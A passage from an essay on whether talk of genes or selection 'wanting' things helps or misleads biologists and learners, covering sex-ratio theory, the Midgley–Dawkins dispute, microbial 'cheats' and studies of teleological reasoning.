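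We can reach the same answer without any wants. Suppose $N$ mothers have $n$ young each, a fraction $r$ of all the young are sons, and the next generation will contain $G$ grandchildren. The $rnN$ sons father all the grandchildren, so each son can expect $G/(rnN)$ of them. Each daughter can expect $G/((1-r)nN)$. If a rare allele makes its carrier have a fraction $x$ of sons, her expected number of grandchildren is

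$$W(x) = nx\cdot\frac{G}{rnN} + n(1-x)\cdot\frac{G}{(1-r)nN} = \frac{G}{N}\left(\frac{x}{r} + \frac{1-x}{1-r}\right)$$

For an ordinary mother $x = r$, and the bracket equals 2. If a fifth of the young are sons and the allele raises a carrier's share of sons to a half, the bracket is 0.5/0.2 + 0.5/0.8, or 3.125, so the carrier has 56 per cent more grandchildren than other mothers. She passes the allele to half her young whatever their sex, so it becomes more common and the share of sons rises. This continues until $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

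At that point the bracket equals 2 for every value of $x$. A mother with ten daughters can expect as many grandchildren as a mother with five daughters and five sons, so an allele for balanced families has no advantage. In a large population, the balance could consist of mothers who have only sons and mothers who have only daughters. The first version of the argument makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that each gene wants its mother to have equal numbers of sons and daughters.

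The answer changes for a driving Y chromosome. The Y goes only to sons, so a mother's total number of grandchildren doesn't measure how many copies of it she leaves. The chromosome can keep spreading long after males have begun to outnumber females.

Asking who wants what has nevertheless led biologists to results they might not have looked for. In ants, males develop from unfertilised eggs. As a result, a worker is three times as closely related to a full sister as to a brother, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare reasoned that the queen would "want" the colony to put equal resources into both sexes, and that the workers would "want" it to put three times as much into their sisters as into their brothers. In about twenty species, they found that the ratio of the total weight of young queens to that of males was much closer to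 three to one than to one to one.

Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman objected a year later that brothers who compete with each other for mates could also produce a surplus of females. In 1994 Liselotte Sundström reported a better test in a species of wood ant. Colonies whose queen had mated once raised mostly females, while those whose queen had mated with several males, so that many of the workers were only half-sisters, raised mostly males. Trivers and Hare found all this by imagining a disagreement, though it can also be derived from allele frequencies.

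### Selfish genes and jealous atoms

A fierce quarrel about such language began in 1979, when the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins's popular book on the gene's-eye view. Another philosopher, J. L. Mackie, had drawn moral lessons from the book in the journal *Philosophy*. Midgley replied there that genes cannot be selfish or unselfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". She argued that selfishness requires motives, which genes don't have. She also thought Dawkins was using genetics to revive the old, mistaken view that people are selfish at heart.

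Dawkins answered in the same journal in 1981. He had said in the book that he was defining selfishness by its effects: a thing is selfish if it behaves so as to increase its own chances of survival at the expense of another's, whether or not it has a motive. He argued that Midgley could dislike this definition, but she couldn't substitute her own and then call the result nonsense. He compared his usage to that of physicists, who say that some particles have "charm" without anyone objecting that particles cannot be charming.

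Dawkins was right about the definition, and Midgley later apologised for her tone while keeping her basic objections. But "charm" is a safer word than "selfish", because nobody infers from it that particles are pleasant. In the opening chapter of his book, Dawkins told readers to teach their children generosity because "we are born selfish". That claim is about people's motives and doesn't follow from facts about genes, since a gene can leave more copies by making a mother devoted to her son. In the introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition, he asked readers to delete the sentence. Midgley was wrong that nobody can give "selfish gene" a sensible meaning, but she had noticed that Dawkins slid from one meaning to another after warning against it.

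### Plots, strategies and cheats

In a 2009 book that Veit (2021) quotes at length in *Agential thinking*, Godfrey-Smith made a broader complaint. Borrowing a phrase from the biologist Richard Francis, he warned of "Darwinian paranoia", the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution. Talk of agents triggers the mental habits people use to deal with other people. Once someone has seen that a trait could be part of a plan, an explanation without a plan feels incomplete. Men's nipples are a familiar example. Human embryos begin to form nipples before their bodies differ by sex, and that may be the whole explanation, but people are tempted to keep looking for a purpose.

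To show how strong these habits are, Veit cites a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. In it, two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens. Of 34 people who watched the film and described what happened, all but one spoke of the shapes as living things, usually people, that chased, hid or fought.

Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith had given no examples of biologists misled by agent talk. Godfrey-Smith replied with a model by Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Suppose that alleles A and B each make a microbe release a chemical that helps its neighbour, and that a microbe with both alleles dies. A microbe that releases the chemical loses 1 unit of fitness, and its neighbour gains 3. If microbes with A always live beside microbes with B, each gains 2 units overall, while microbes with neither allele live beside their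 own kind and gain nothing. Both alleles spread, although the help that A gives never reaches another copy of A. Someone who believed that a selfish gene must collect the benefit of every generous act would expect the helping to disappear.

This is a good objection to that belief, but less clearly an objection to thinking about agents, because someone who pictured two traders exchanging favours would have predicted the result correctly. Godfrey-Smith answers that calling A and B partners only repeats that both do well when they live side by side. Even if that is so, a repetition that helps people get the right answer is what Gardner means by a tool.

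Veit tries to supply the missing examples from research on microbes. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in an undisturbed beaker, mutants appear that make a kind of glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise within the mat that use the oxygen but make no glue, and they multiply until the mat falls apart. Biologists call these mutants cheats. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed in 2010 that such cells might also help mats to reproduce, because they can leave and start new ones. In an experiment published in 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared groups that reproduced through cheats with groups from which cheats were purged. The groups that reproduced through cheats became fitter as groups. Veit argues that the word "cheat" had made a simple idea hard to see, since people assume that a cheat is a problem to solve.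 He cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who recommends calling the two kinds of cell "producers" and "non-producers".

Tarnita's words are clearer, and using them has no drawback. But Rainey and Kerr called their paper *Cheats as First Propagules*, so the word "cheats" evidently didn't stop them from having the idea. Veit has shown how agent talk could lead biologists to overlook a hypothesis, but not that it ever has. He concedes that such talk has often been useful and doubts that anyone will ever get rid of it. The beetles bred for small populations are a stronger case against agent talk, because people expected restraint and the evidence pointed to cannibalism.

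### Does the wording mislead learners?

Most people who hear that selection "wants" something can't check the phrase against the equations, as professional biologists can. Psychologists have studied how readily people accept explanations by purpose. In 1999 Deborah Kelemen reported that American children of seven and eight often preferred to say that rocks were pointy so that animals could scratch themselves, rather than because bits of material had built up over time. Adults usually chose the physical explanation.

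Adults don't lose the preference altogether. Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) asked about 80 physical scientists at leading American universities to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had only a few seconds for each statement accepted more of the false explanations than those who had as long as they liked, although they still did well on control questions. Scientists made fewer such mistakes than undergraduates did, but no fewer than scholars in the humanities.

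These results show that people tend to explain things by purposes, but not that anyone's wording made them do so. Cristine Legare, Jonathan Lane and Margaret Evans (2013) tested wording directly by telling 88 children aged five to twelve about animals that changed over generations. Some children heard that the animals needed to change, others that the animals wanted to, and others an account of natural selection. The children tended to explain the changes in the terms they had heard.

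Better wording can also help. In 2014 Kelemen and colleagues read children aged five to eight a picture book about "pilosas", invented animals that evolve thinner trunks after the insects they eat move into narrow tunnels. The book explained which pilosas got enough to eat and had young, and avoided saying that they needed or tried to change. Afterwards many of the children could explain what had happened and apply the idea to a different animal, and they still could three months later.

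Older students can learn to resist explanations that appeal to purpose. Jason Wingert and colleagues (2022) studied 83 undergraduates, some of whom took a course on evolution that openly challenged such explanations. By the end of the term, those students accepted fewer of these explanations and understood natural selection better, while students in a physiology course changed much less. But the students weren't randomly assigned to the courses, and those in the evolution course also spent a term learning about evolution, so the challenges may not explain the whole difference.

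People can also accept a phrase without believing it. When Pinchas Tamir and Anat Zohar interviewed 28 Israeli high-school students in 1991, many accepted sentences that gave plants and animals human purposes, but fewer reasoned as if the plants meant to do anything. The studies with children and students mostly tested statements about what rocks are for or what animals need. They give teachers good reason to avoid "the giraffe needed a longer neck". "Selection wanted a longer neck" plausibly does similar harm, since it also leaves out the short-necked giraffes that had fewer young, but these experiments didn't test that.

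### Replacing "cares about" with a claim about variants

A biologist can say "selection cares about camouflage" without being misled, as long as she can replace it with a sentence that names the variants, their rivals and the conditions in which one of them leaves more descendants. Some sentences of this kind are easy to replace, some turn out to need a correction, and some have no replacement.

| Sentence about selection | Claim about which variants spread |
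|---|---|
| It wants moths to match the bark | Where birds hunt moths by sight, alleles for the colour of the bark become more common |
| It wants mothers to have equal numbers of sons and daughters | When one sex is scarce, alleles for having more of that sex spread; at equal numbers, none has an advantage |
| It wanted Lenski's bacteria to eat citrate | Once some cells could use citrate, those that used it well left more descendants |
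| It wants mice to survive as a species | None |

The second replacement contradicts the sentence beside it, as the example of the ten daughters showed. The third no longer suggests that selection was waiting, since citrate use could not be favoured until some cells were capable of it. In the last row, "alleles that help the species to survive become more common" would not work as a replacement, because *t* and the driving Y are counterexamples.

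The replacement should also be a claim that could be false. "Birds will make dark moths rarer now that the air is clean" could have been false, and Majerus spent six years testing it. "Selection cares about fitness" does not meet this requirement if it means only that variants leaving more descendants become more common.
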